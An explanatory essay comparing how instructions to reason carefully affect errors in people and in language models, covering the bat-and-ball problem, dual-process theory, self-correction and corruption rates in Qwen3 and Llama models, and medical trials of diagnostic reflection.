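# Do Instructions to Reason Carefully Reduce Errors in Language Models as They Do, or Fail to, in People?

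## What counts as careful thinking in people and in language models

Deliberation is the thinking that happens between a first answer and a final one. Psychologists have studied for decades whether people make fewer mistakes when told to deliberate by slowing down, considering the opposite or checking their work. Users and developers now give similar instructions to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, asking them to think step by step and to criticise and correct their own answers. For a model, deliberation means the text it generates before its answer.

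Whether instructions to reason carefully reduce errors in both people and language models, or in neither, depends a good deal on the kind of error and on what the instruction changes.

### The bat-and-ball problem

A surprising amount of this research relies on one short arithmetic problem. In *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, Frederick (2005) told people that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, then asked them the price of the ball.

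The answer that comes to mind is 10 cents. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Frederick, in a passage that the essay *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* quotes, put this down to the way $1.10 splits naturally into a dollar and ten cents, and to ten cents being roughly the right size. But if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Call the price of the ball b. The bat then costs b + 1.00, and

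b + (b + 1.00) = 1.10, so 2b = 0.10 and b = 0.05.

The ball costs 5 cents. Hardly anyone finds this difficult once they see it, which is why the problem is useful. Frederick observed that nearly everyone who avoids 10 cents arrives at 5, so catching the error is almost the same as solving the problem. Some of those who got it right had written 10 cents in the margin and crossed it out, but nobody had crossed out 5 cents in favour of 10. People do much better when a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. That problem has no tempting wrong answer, so people have to work out the right one (12 cents). Frederick combined the bat and ball with two similar problems to make the Cognitive Reflection Test. Of 3,428 respondents, most of them students, 17% solved all three problems and 33% solved none.

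A general instruction, such as "Be careful, this one is tricky", encourages caution without specifying what to do differently. A specific strategy, such as "Add your two prices and see whether they make $1.10", prescribes a step. Both are attempts at debiasing, the usual term for interventions meant to reduce a systematic error of judgement. A person who learns to check their answer to the bat-and-ball problem may or may not go on to check a diagnosis or a tax return. Transfer is improvement on tasks other than those trained or tested. It is called near transfer if the new tasks resemble the old ones and far transfer if they do not.

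### Fast answers and second thoughts

The standard explanation of the 10-cent answer is dual-process theory, a family of accounts that divide thinking into a fast, intuitive kind and a slow, deliberate kind. *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) defends a version in which fast processes supply a default answer that reflection may or may not replace. On this view, reflection is typically slow, but its defining features are that it uses working memory, which holds a few items while a person works on them, and that it allows a person to reason from a supposition. For example, a person can suppose that the ball costs 10 cents and work out what the bat would then cost. The two kinds of thinking are often called System 1 and System 2. Stanovich popularised those labels in 1999, but he and Evans have since stopped using them because they suggest that exactly two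 systems in the brain produce the two kinds of thinking.

De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, explains how the theory accounts for bias. Deliberation takes effort, which people try to minimise, so most stop at their intuitive answer. Only those with enough motivation and mental capacity go on to the calculation that would overturn it. On this account, a wrong answer to the bat-and-ball problem is a failure to deliberate, and more deliberation should lead to fewer errors. Experimenters have tested this by limiting deliberation, with a tight deadline or something to memorise while answering. Others have tried to increase it. Medical educators, for instance, use guided reflection, which Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018) describe in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*. The diagnostician gives the first diagnosis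 that comes to mind, goes back to the case for details that support or contradict it, proposes alternatives, checks each in the same way, and then ranks them all.

Psychologists dispute the theory. Evans and Stanovich, who defend it, group the criticisms into five: the definitions are many and vague, the features said to go together often don't, fast and slow thinking may differ only in degree, a single kind of process could explain the same data, and the evidence for the theory is weak. They think the critics overstate their case, but they concede much of the first two points. They also reject as a fallacy the popular belief that fast thinking always causes bias and slow thinking always produces the right answer.

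De Neys challenges a deeper assumption, exclusivity, which holds that people can reach certain correct answers only by deliberation and not by intuition. De Neys finds no solid basis for it, and some people's first answer to such problems is already correct. Deliberation also does more than correct first answers. *Defining deliberation for dual-process models of reasoning* distinguishes four functions: response control, response generation, response justification and regulation. Somebody who spends an extra minute on justification may only find better reasons for the wrong answer, 10 cents. Belief entrenchment occurs when further thought systematically moves people towards the view they started with, whatever the evidence.

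It is reasonable to expect more deliberation to reduce errors only when the first answer is wrong, the person is able to recognize that it is wrong, and the extra thought goes into checking it.

### How written steps work in a language model

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position t, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary given the text so far, written P(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1)). The software around it picks one token, appends it, and runs the computation again on the longer text. Whatever the model has already written is therefore input to what it writes next, just as the user's question is.

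Suppose a prompt contains the bat-and-ball problem and a request for the number alone. If "10" is the most probable continuation, the model will most likely output it. If the text first works through "let the ball cost b", "the bat costs b + 1.00" and "2b = 0.10", those lines are part of the model's input when it produces the price, and they make "5" much more probable. A mistaken line affects later ones in the same way.

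Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, give a more formal reason why the extra text can matter. One run of the model, called a forward pass, goes through a fixed number of layers. Many problems require a search in which each step depends on the previous one and the number of steps can't be known in advance. A single pass has no good way to carry out such a search or to stop at the right moment. Written steps let the model record a partial result and continue from it. Nwadike and colleagues cite an idealised analysis by Merrill and Sabharwal, which found that a model that may write t(n) tokens for an input of length n can simulate t(n) steps of a Turing machine, the standard abstract computer. This result describes what such a model could do in principle, and a trained model may still use its tokens badly.

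Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. A reasoning model does this without being asked, because its developers have trained it to produce a long reasoning trace first. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the dominant training method. Developers first train the model to imitate worked examples, then use reinforcement learning to reward it for solutions that a checker can verify as correct. This training leads to long traces and to self-reflection, in which the model generates text that returns to earlier steps and questions them. Researchers still disagree about whether the reinforcement stage adds new ability or mostly brings out what the model could already do.

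Many of these models have a thinking mode, a setting that turns the reasoning trace on or off in the same model. Developers can often also choose a level of effort, from none to high (*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, 2026). The reasoning budget is the amount of text a model may generate, or an experimenter makes it generate, before it answers.

An instruction differs from a setting in how it affects the model. An instruction adds words to the prompt, and its effect depends on how training has shaped the model's response to such words. A setting determines whether the model produces a reasoning trace at all, or how long the trace may be. The nearest human equivalents are telling a student to be careful and giving the student another ten minutes. Adding "think step by step" to the bat-and-ball problem could lead an older model to write out reasoning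 when it otherwise would have written none. A current reasoning model with its thinking mode on would reason anyway, so adding the same words tests only whether a reminder has any further effect. Applying findings from the first kind of experiment to the second requires further evidence.

People and models can also deliberate about an answer they have already given. Self-critique is text in which a model assesses its own answer, and self-correction is the model's revision of that answer. The revision is intrinsic if the model receives no outside information, and external if it receives a test result, a source or somebody else's feedback. Because revision can introduce errors as well as fix them, judging it requires two measures. The correction rate is the share of initially wrong answers that become right after deliberation, and the corruption rate is the share of initially right answers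 that become wrong. Lambe and colleagues count both kinds of change among medical students and call the second "backfiring".

### Four sources of error

The 10-cent answer comes from a misleading cue. People who give it can add and subtract, but the wording of the problem suggests a number before they have done either. De Neys describes a similar problem in which people win a prize for drawing a red marble. One tray holds 10 marbles, one of them red, and another holds 100 marbles, nine of them red. Many people draw from the large tray because it has more red marbles, although their chance of winning is 9% there and 10% with the small tray. To get such a problem right, a person has to notice the cue and ignore it.

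By contrast, Frederick uses the square root of 19,163 as an example of a problem where intuition does not help. Finding the answer, 138.43 to two decimal places, requires applying a method without a slip. People can also make a procedural slip in the bat-and-ball problem, for example by reaching 2b = 0.10 and then writing b = 0.20. Going over the steps again can catch this mistake, provided that the second pass does not repeat it.

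Careful thinking can correct reasoning errors, but it cannot supply missing knowledge. Someone working out the price of a bat, for example, cannot learn who made it by thinking longer. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) uses this distinction to classify test questions by the mental processing they demand. A question that needs both recall and reasoning is classed as System 1 if a model would fail it mainly because it lacks the knowledge, and as System 2 if a model that has the knowledge would fail it mainly through reasoning errors. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a person or a model may have a fact in memory but fail to produce it at the first attempt. Thinking might then help with the retrieval.

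People can also have misplaced confidence in their answers. Frederick asked respondents what proportion of other people would solve the bat-and-ball problem. Those who correctly answered 5 cents guessed 62%, and those who wrongly answered 10 cents guessed 92%. Both estimates were far too high, but the people who got the problem wrong thought it was easier. This kind of confidence removes the reason to recheck a wrong answer, though it doesn't cause the error. An instruction to double-check when unsure would therefore not prompt these people to check.

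Confidence matters even more for questions of fact. Factual accuracy is how well statements match reality. The simplest way to test it is with closed-book questions, which a person or model must answer from memory, without search or documents. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Abstention means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know".

These quantities can move in different directions. For example, a model might answer 100 closed-book questions and get 60 right and 40 wrong. When told to answer only if it is sure, it might get 55 right and 15 wrong and abstain on 30. Its accuracy over all the questions would drop by five percentage points and its false answers would fall by more than half, with no change in its knowledge. Whether the instruction "worked" depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer, and for a medical question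 it may be much worse.

### Similar answers, different processes

Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, gave the Cognitive Reflection Test to several models. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, made errors that closely resembled people's intuitive ones, while the later ChatGPT and GPT-4 avoided them. The later models may have learned to deliberate, or they may have reproduced answers from their training data. The test's bat-and-ball problem has been in print with its solution since 2005, so a model could output the correct answer, 5 cents, without doing the algebra.

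The dual-process vocabulary has nonetheless spread through AI research. Dozens of studies use it as a guide to improving models, according to *Augment* (2025), a report from the consultancy Behavioural Insights (BIT). Papers disagree on how well it fits language models. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) equates intuition with an immediate answer or a short chain of thought and deliberation with a long one, and treats the 5-cent answer as the product of the longer process. *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure* (2026) holds that language models lack any explicit structure like System 2. The first proposal is convenient for designing experiments, but it defines deliberation by length, which is not what makes thinking reflective on Evans and Stanovich's account.

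People and language models can get similar scores on a test while struggling with different questions. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models and 100 people on 30 well-known riddles and on versions altered to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which follows from counting the days. Overall, the models answered 67.9% correctly and the people 65.8%. But the models solved 84.9% of the real riddles and only 50.7% of the altered ones, where they kept finding tricks that were not there, while the people solved 50.5% of the real riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones. All the models ran with their thinking mode off, so the study covers only their immediate answers and doesn't show whether a reasoning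 trace would have changed them.

A trace would not settle how a model reached its answer either. Hu and colleagues list a mismatch between the written steps and the internal computation among the known failures of reasoning models, so algebra ending in "5 cents" is weak evidence that the algebra produced the answer. Researchers can still give people and models the same kind of instruction and count the errors before and after. If errors fall in both groups, the instruction has helped both, possibly for unrelated reasons.

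## How many errors a second thought fixes and how many it creates

Counting errors before and after deliberation gives only the net effect. If accuracy rises by four percentage points, deliberation may have fixed four wrong answers in every hundred and spoiled no right ones, or it may have fixed twelve and spoiled eight. In the second case, anyone who started with the right answer ran a real risk of losing it.

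### The break-even point

Let p be the share of questions that a person or model gets right at first, f the correction rate and b the corruption rate. Deliberation makes a share f of the wrong answers right, which adds (1 − p)f to accuracy. It makes a share b of the right answers wrong, which takes away pb. So

change in accuracy = (1 − p)f − pb.

This is positive when f > p(f + b), or equivalently when

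p < f/(f + b).

Above that break-even accuracy, deliberation creates more errors than it fixes. This can happen even when it corrects a much larger share of the wrong answers than it spoils of the right ones, because so few answers were wrong to begin with.

A model that spoils few of its right answers can still lose accuracy by revising if it had few wrong answers to fix. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, revise their own answers. Llama-3.1-8B repaired 35.0% of its wrong answers on GSM8K, a test of grade-school arithmetic problems, and spoiled 19.1% of its right ones. It gained 25.5 points because it started at 17% accuracy, far below its break-even point of 65%, above which revision spoils more answers than it repairs. The larger Llama-3.1-70B, answering yes/no questions about short passages, also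 repaired 35.0% and spoiled only 5.4%, but it lost 1.1 points because it started at 89%, just above its break-even point of 87%.

The same fraction turns up when a model revises its answer again and again. If f and b stay the same from round to round, then, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, show, accuracy after t rounds is

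U − (1 − f − b)^t (U − p), where U = f/(f + b).

The second term shrinks with each round, so accuracy moves towards U from whichever side it started. Yang and colleagues ran five rounds on eight models and found that the measured accuracy followed the formula closely. When they changed a model's starting accuracy, its final accuracy stayed the same. A model that starts above U therefore gets worse with every round.

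### Thinking on and off in the same model

The most useful counts for factual questions come from *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). The paper tests five sizes of Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba. It compares their answers to questions from TriviaQA, a large trivia collection, with thinking mode off and on. To turn thinking off, the software inserts an empty reasoning block after the question, and the model answers directly.

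With the 8-billion-parameter model, 36.08% of answers were wrong in both modes and 44.68% were right in both. Another 11.74% went from wrong to right when thinking was on, and 7.50% went from right to wrong. The model's accuracy without thinking was therefore 44.68 + 7.50 = 52.18%, and the rates follow:

f = 11.74 / (100 − 52.18) = 24.6%

b = 7.50 / 52.18 = 14.4%

f/(f + b) = 24.6 / (24.6 + 14.4) = 63%

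Thinking raised the model's accuracy from 52.18% to 56.42%, as expected for a starting accuracy below the break-even point of 63%. But this gain of about four points came from changes to 19% of the answers. The model went from right to wrong on 7.50% of all questions, which is about one in seven of those it could answer correctly without thinking.

The table gives these figures for all five sizes. The correction rate, corruption rate and break-even point are calculated from the shares Wang and colleagues report.

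| Qwen3 size (parameters) | Right, thinking off (p) | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Right, thinking on | Correction rate (f) | Corruption rate (b) | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 24.70% | 12.32% | 5.38% | 31.64% | 16.4% | 21.8% | 43% |
| 4 billion | 39.79% | 12.15% | 5.83% | 46.11% | 20.2% | 14.7% | 58% |
| 8 billion | 52.18% | 11.74% | 7.50% | 56.42% | 24.6% | 14.4% | 63% |
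| 14 billion | 59.11% | 10.45% | 6.75% | 62.81% | 25.6% | 11.4% | 69% |
| 32 billion | 61.19% | 10.22% | 6.27% | 65.14% | 26.3% | 10.2% | 72% |

The larger models fixed a larger share of their errors and changed a smaller share of their right answers to wrong ones. They still gained less from thinking (about 4 points for the largest, 7 for the smallest) because they had fewer errors to fix.

Break-even accuracy varies by task, so the 63% is not a fixed property of the 8B model, let alone of language models. On NQ_Open, another set of factual questions, the same model had a correction rate of 15% and a corruption rate of 21%, which puts break-even at 42%. Its accuracy started at 39% and rose barely a point. On GSM8K it started at 90%, but thinking fixed 60% of the remaining errors and spoiled only 1% of the right answers, so break-even was about 98% and accuracy rose to 95%. Low initial accuracy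 doesn't guarantee a gain either. The smallest model got only 15% right on PopQA, a third factual test, and thinking fixed 4.09% of its answers and spoiled 4.10%.

In the table, f rises with ability, but this is not always so. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), weaker models corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one. The paper's explanation is that a strong model has already avoided the easy mistakes, so the ones left are harder to correct. The two results may not conflict, because that experiment had models revise a finished answer, whereas Wang and colleagues switched a mode on. Still, f and b have to be measured for each new model or task.

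In one right-to-wrong case, Qwen3 was asked which country administers Christmas Island. It correctly answered Australia with thinking off, but with thinking on it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom. Wang and colleagues call such cases thinking-induced hallucination. Their counts may also include cases where the model didn't hallucinate, because their grading treats "I don't know" as incorrect. A switch from a right answer to an abstention would therefore be counted the same way as a switch to a false answer.

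Training can make thinking less likely to turn a right answer wrong. Wang and colleagues trained two of the models by reinforcement learning on groups of eight answers to each question, six with thinking and two without. An answer earned credit by scoring above its group's average, so the model was penalized when thinking made it miss a fact it could state directly. Training raised the 4B model's accuracy on TriviaQA with thinking on from 46.12% to 49.12%, and fewer right answers turned wrong. Reinforcement learning on the same questions using only answers with thinking hardly changed the number of right answers lost.

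### Flips that happen by chance

Some of these changes would have happened even without switching modes. A model usually picks each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Wang and colleagues set it to 0.7 with thinking off and 0.6 with thinking on. At temperatures like these, a model asked the same question twice in the same mode will sometimes give different answers.

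Suppose a model always gets 50 of 100 questions right, always gets 30 wrong, and has an even chance of getting each of the other 20 right. On a typical first run it scores 60. On a second run in the same mode it scores about 60 again, but about 5 of the 20 uncertain questions have gone from wrong to right and 5 from right to wrong. The apparent correction rate is 5/40, or 12.5%, and the apparent corruption rate is 5/60, or 8.3%. If an experimenter had added "think carefully" before the second run, they might report both rates as effects of the instruction even if it had no effect.

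On average, chance changes as many answers from wrong to right as from right to wrong, so it inflates f and b but does not affect the net change. (In the example, f/(f + b) is exactly 60%, the starting accuracy.) The 8B model's gain of about four points is therefore more reliable than either of the rates behind it, and 14.4% is best read as an upper limit on how often thinking itself introduces errors. Running the model twice with thinking off would show how many answers change anyway, but Wang and colleagues report no such baseline for their transition table.

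Their training data offer a partial substitute. To find questions on which the choice between thinking and direct mode mattered, they took six answers in each mode to 76,523 trivia questions. For the 4B model, they kept a question if all six thinking answers were right and all six direct answers were wrong, or if direct mode gave at least five more right answers than thinking mode. If the mode made no difference, at most about 0.3% of questions would pass by chance, but 5,660 passed, or 7.4%. Thinking mode clearly changes what the model gets right, although the total includes both questions it helps with and questions it hurts.

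Chance also inflates the apparent benefit of thinking only when it helps. Always picking the better of the 8B model's two answers, one with thinking and one without, would give 63.9% accuracy on TriviaQA, compared with 56.4% from thinking every time. But part of that gain comes from having two tries. When Wang and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict from the question whether to switch thinking on, accuracy was 54.9%, lower than with thinking always on.

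### People who answer twice

Psychologists get the same four counts from people with the two-response experiment. Participants first give whatever answer comes to mind, usually against a deadline or while holding something in memory, then see the problem again and take as long as they like. Thompson and colleagues used the method in 2011 and found that people hardly ever changed their answers. But the researchers had only asked them to answer quickly, so some may have deliberated before the first answer.

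In *Fast logic?*, Bago and De Neys (2017) tried to rule that out using two kinds of problem with a tempting wrong answer. In the first, participants read about a group of, for example, 995 IT technicians and 5 boxers. They were told that a person chosen at random from the group was "strong", and had to say which job that person was more likely to have. The description suggests a boxer, but the numbers favour a technician. In the second, participants judged whether a conclusion followed logically from two premises. The conclusion was either believable but invalid, or unbelievable but valid.

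In one experiment, participants had three seconds to answer. Bago and De Neys chose that limit by timing other people who only read the problems and clicked on an option at random. In another, participants memorised a pattern of four dots in a grid before each problem and had to pick it out after their first answer. Participants in a further experiment had both the time limit and the memory task, and those in another were only asked to answer fast.

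Of the correct final answers, 74.8% on the group problems and 87.6% on the logic problems had been correct the first time. Deadlines and dot patterns did not make these early correct answers any rarer. If intuition supplied the tempting answer and deliberation corrected it, as in the standard account, most people who ended up right should have started out wrong.

Reflection changed whether an answer was right in about 11% of trials. On the group problems, it fixed 15% of wrong answers and spoiled 10% of right ones, raising accuracy from 33% to 40%. On the logic problems, it fixed 11% and spoiled 8%, raising accuracy from 46% to 48%. The larger Qwen3 models spoiled right answers at similar rates, but the comparison is loose because psychologists chose the human problems to mislead people, unlike the trivia questions. Some of the changes are presumably noise, as with the models. To measure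 how many, experimenters would need to have people answer twice under the same time limit, which none of the four experiments did.

### Were the first answers really intuitive?

Each problem offered two options, so a participant who clicked at random would be right half the time. Bago and De Neys reply that people did much better on control problems, where the tempting answer was also the correct one. In the group version, participants were right both times in 90% of control trials, which is hard to explain by guessing. The figure was 73% in the logic version, so their reply is weaker there.

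Bago and De Neys (2019), in *The Smart System 1*, applied the method to the bat-and-ball problem and, over seven studies, again found that people whose final answer was correct had often given it as their first answer. A follow-up by Raoelison and De Neys (2019), *Do we de-bias ourselves?*, complicates this finding. They gave 62 people 50 versions of the problem, replacing the bat and ball with dogs and cats or other things. Thirty-eight people (61%) gave mostly wrong answers at both stages throughout. Another 10 started out wrong but began answering correctly before the twentieth problem. The remaining 14 gave a correct final answer to the very first problem, but only 5 of them had also given a correct first answer. Most of the other nine reached the correct answer by deliberating once or twice and from then on gave it immediately.

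A correct hunch may come from deliberation a minute earlier, or years earlier in a maths class. Such hunches are therefore a poor guide to how people would answer if they never deliberated. An experiment with many similar problems will also tend to count as intuitive some answers that people originally had to work out.

Frederick, who introduced the bat-and-ball problem, isn't persuaded that most correct answers to it are intuitive. Meyer and Frederick (2023) reassess the evidence and present 59 new studies of the problem. They accept that some people get it right without reflecting, but dispute how many do and by what process. Nearly half of their online participants stuck with 10 cents even after the experimenters told them outright that it was wrong, according to the cognitive scientist Nick Byrd, who reviews the paper in *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*.

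Byrd, Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Us What You Really Think*, had 201 people think aloud while they solved a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test that needs no mathematics. Most of the correct answers came with audible reflection, and most of the tempting wrong ones did not. Across Byrd's think-aloud work, the share of correct answers that people reach without reflecting runs from about 20% to 80%, with the bat-and-ball problem at the high end, so both camps could be right about the problems they study. Feiman (2023), in *Conflict Paradigms Cannot Reveal Competence*, agrees with De Neys that correct answers need not come from deliberation, but raises the more basic objection that experiments which set one process against another permit few conclusions about how either works by itself.

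Whether a first answer was right matters more for counting the errors fixed and created than where the answer came from. If many people are right from the start, then p, the share of first answers that are correct, is higher than the standard account implies, and an instruction to reconsider can fix fewer errors and spoil more correct answers.

### Choosing the comparison

Giving a first answer can affect a person's second. Somebody who has just clicked "boxer" may stick with it to be consistent, or may suspect it was wrong because they are being asked again. To check for this, experimenters need a separate group that answers only once, with no time pressure.

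*How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?* reports such a comparison, with about 200 people in each of two versions of the two-response procedure. In both versions, people made fewer errors in their second answers than in their first. But compared with people who answered once at their own pace, their second answers were no more accurate in the standard version and less accurate in a modified version. Much of the improvement between answers may therefore be recovery from the time pressure. A correction rate from this kind of experiment measures what people lose when they can't deliberate, and asking an unhurried person to think harder could help much less.

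An experimenter can test a model twice without its first answer affecting its second. When Wang and colleagues turned thinking on, the model's input did not include its earlier direct answer. The input to Zhang's models did include their earlier answers, which makes them a closer match for people in a two-response experiment, who can remember what they first said. Psychologists can avoid the problem of memory by assigning some people to answer fast and others to answer slowly. But then no one answers under both conditions, so the experiment measures only the net change in accuracy, not f and b separately.

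Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, used both designs to study factual accuracy. Their participants judged true and false news headlines, first with little chance to deliberate and then without limits, while a separate group judged them once, also without limits. In their first answers, people believed false headlines more than they did in their final answers and more than the separate group did. Belief in true headlines did not differ in this way. Deliberation reduced one kind of error without a net increase in the other, although the average could still conceal some people who stopped believing a true headline and others who started believing it.

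## General instructions to slow down or avoid bias

A psychologist can make people deliberate by showing them a problem again and lifting the time limit. Teachers, hospital managers and chatbot users can usually only ask for more careful thought, which is a weaker method. Requests such as "slow down", "be thorough" or "watch out for bias" take almost no effort to make, and they rest on the assumption that the person or chatbot could do better by trying harder.

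Medical diagnosis is a good way to test that assumption in people. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* (Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues, 2020) describes a patient with obesity and poorly controlled diabetes whose left leg is painful, warm and red. An emergency doctor may recognise the pattern of cellulitis, a skin infection. But if the patient has also had recent surgery, has barely moved since, and takes an oral contraceptive, the doctor should consider a blood clot in a deep vein.

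A request for care prevents this error only if the doctor comes to suspect the first diagnosis, knows which details would point to another one, and goes back to look for them. Hartigan and colleagues give a similar list for debiasing: a doctor has to know the common biases, notice when one is occurring, decide to intervene, and apply a strategy successfully. The request supplies none of this. At best it makes the doctor more willing to search, and a doctor who does not associate contraceptives with clots can search for a long time without recognizing the relevant detail.

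### Telling doctors to slow down

Norman, Sherbino and colleagues (2014), in *The etiology of diagnostic errors*, gave 20 internal medicine cases to 204 second-year residents, who are qualified doctors in further training. They told the 96 residents who took part in 2010 to be as quick as possible without making mistakes, and the 108 who took part in 2011 to be careful, thorough and reflective. The careful group took longer, at 89 seconds a case compared with 69, but its accuracy was almost the same, at 45.0% compared with 44.5%. Even if that difference were real, it would mean only one more correct diagnosis in every 200 cases, and those cases would take more than an hour longer in total.

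The two groups came from different years, so the comparison was not randomised, and a stronger 2010 group could have hidden a benefit of slowing down. The fast residents also had over a minute per case and a reminder not to make mistakes, so they were not making snap judgements. The experiment therefore tests what another 20 seconds of care adds to ordinary brisk work, which is roughly the most that a general instruction to slow down could be expected to produce. Hartigan and colleagues cite another trial, with emergency physicians and residents, in which slower conditions and freedom from interruptions did not improve accuracy either.

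In both of Norman's groups, residents took 17 seconds longer on cases they got wrong than on those they got right. Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, found the same pattern within individuals. Their 117 residents spent an average of 115 seconds on cases they diagnosed correctly and 129 on those they got wrong. This pattern counts against the idea that most wrong diagnoses are hasty ones. It doesn't show that thinking longer causes errors, since people spend more time on hard cases and also get more of them wrong.

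Staal's residents also rated their confidence, which bears on whether doctors can tell when to recheck an answer. They were about 12 points more confident, on a 100-point scale, in their correct diagnoses than in their wrong ones, so they had some sense of where the errors were. But they wanted to consult another source for 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of those they got right, a difference that could be due to chance. If wanting another source is a fair sign of doubt, an instruction to recheck doubtful cases would have had them recheck most of their correct diagnoses and skip about a third of their wrong ones.

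A checklist can give more detail about what being careful involves. In *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019) built one around the word SLOW, whose letters stand for "Sure?", "Look/Lacking/Link", "Opposite" and "Worst case scenario". They randomly assigned doctors and medical students to solve ten online cases with or without the checklist, each case designed to trigger a particular bias. The checklist group got 2.8 cases right on average, and the control group got 3.1 (p = .49).

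O'Sullivan and Schofield's trial was weak. They recruited 300 people, but most gave up early or rushed through the cases, leaving 74 participants (37 per group) instead of the planned 168. Still, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.94 fewer correct answers with the checklist to 0.45 more, which excludes the benefit they had hoped for of 10 percentage points, or one more correct case out of ten.

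People who used the checklist did not take reliably longer than the control group, and O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether some clicked through the prompts without thinking about them. But that can't be the whole explanation. One case tested base-rate neglect, the failure to account for how common something is, and 73 of the 74 participants got it wrong. A prompt such as "Sure?" won't teach people to use a base rate in a diagnosis if they don't already know how.

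O'Sullivan and Schofield also asked 20 doctors and students, most of whom had the checklist, to think aloud while solving the cases. Those who used it liked it, and it seemed to prompt some of them to reframe a case or make a safer plan. But the trial shows that such impressions are a poor substitute for counting errors.

### Looking again at a first diagnosis

Guided reflection involves much more than being careful, because the doctor has to check a first diagnosis and some alternatives against the case. Lambe and colleagues tested it on 186 fourth- and fifth-year medical students, using four cases. They randomly assigned the students to give only a first impression, to reflect on two alternatives, or to reflect on six. The final diagnosis was correct in 47% of cases with first impressions, 42% with two alternatives and 41% with six. These differences could be due to chance, but there was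 no sign that reflection helped.

In the study by Lambe and colleagues, students who reflected changed 30 wrong diagnoses to right ones and 40 right ones to wrong ones. These 70 changes were reported as 17% of the cases, which implies about 410 diagnoses. About 47% of the first impressions were correct, so reflection corrected roughly 14% of the wrong ones and corrupted roughly 21% of the right ones. At those rates, reflection would break even at an initial accuracy of about 40%, and the students started above that.

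The correct diagnosis was somewhere on the students' lists of alternatives in 70% to 72% of cases. Listing more diagnoses naturally raises the chance of including the right one, but the students had often thought of the right disease and then picked another. Although they had followed the procedure, they seem to have been unable to tell which disease fitted the patient.

Structured reflection partly offset availability bias among medical residents in *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (Mamede, van Gog and colleagues, 2010). Availability bias is the tendency to overestimate the likelihood of a diagnosis because it comes easily to mind. In the study, 36 residents in Rotterdam first evaluated diagnoses for six cases. They then quickly diagnosed eight new cases, four of which resembled earlier ones but had a different cause. Second-year residents scored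 1.55 out of 4 on the look-alikes and 2.19 on the others. When they went through the look-alikes again using structured reflection, their score rose to 2.03.

First-year residents also improved after reflection, from 2.03 to 2.31, but they had shown no availability bias, so their improvement did not come from removing it.

In *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose*, Schmidt, Mamede and colleagues (2014) produced a similar bias by having residents read a Wikipedia article about a disease. Six hours later, the residents scored 0.56 out of 1 on cases that superficially resembled that disease and 0.70 on cases that resembled a disease they had not read about. Reflection countered this bias too.

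The Rotterdam residents' second answers were compared with their own hurried first answers on the same cases, whereas Lambe's reflecting students were compared with a separate group. Some of the residents' gain could therefore come from having more time or a second look rather than from the prescribed steps.

In *Think Twice*, Mamede, Hautz and colleagues separated the effect of seeing a case again from the effect of instructions for reconsidering it. They recruited 167 physicians in Bern who had just sat the 2018 Swiss internal medicine exam and gave them eight difficult cases. For each case, the physicians wrote down a quick diagnosis, saw the case again and gave a final diagnosis. One group had no instructions for the second look. The other groups were told to list findings that supported their initial diagnosis, findings that contradicted it, or both.

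| Instruction for the second look | First diagnosis (0–1) | Final diagnosis (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| List supporting findings | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| List contradicting findings | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| List both | 0.19 | 0.25 |

Overall, the score rose from 0.22 to 0.26, a reliable improvement. The group without instructions gained least, but the differences between groups could be due to chance (p = .15). Physicians who looked for evidence that they were right gained most, which is surprising if considering the opposite reduces errors. No group gave only a single, unhurried answer, so the improvement may partly reflect recovery from a rushed start.

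To explain the conflicting trials, Mamede, Hautz and colleagues argue that reflection helps when doctors return to a definite first diagnosis with the case in front of them, because they may then notice findings they overlooked or misread. They argue that a request to be careful from the start does not prompt doctors to look for mistakes in this way. They add that physicians in Bern spent only about two minutes reflecting, whereas doctors in earlier studies with larger gains spent five to seven minutes and also had to work through alternative diagnoses.

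This accounts well for Norman's result but not for Lambe's, since those students did return to a first diagnosis, with the case available, and consider alternatives. They lacked experience. Hartigan and colleagues note that the benefits of reflection have appeared in residents and physicians but not in students, and suggest that adequate background knowledge may be a precondition. Lambe and colleagues offer two other possibilities: novices may already reason analytically when asked for a first impression, and the study's cases may have been hard without being structurally complex.

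### Faulty reasoning or missing knowledge

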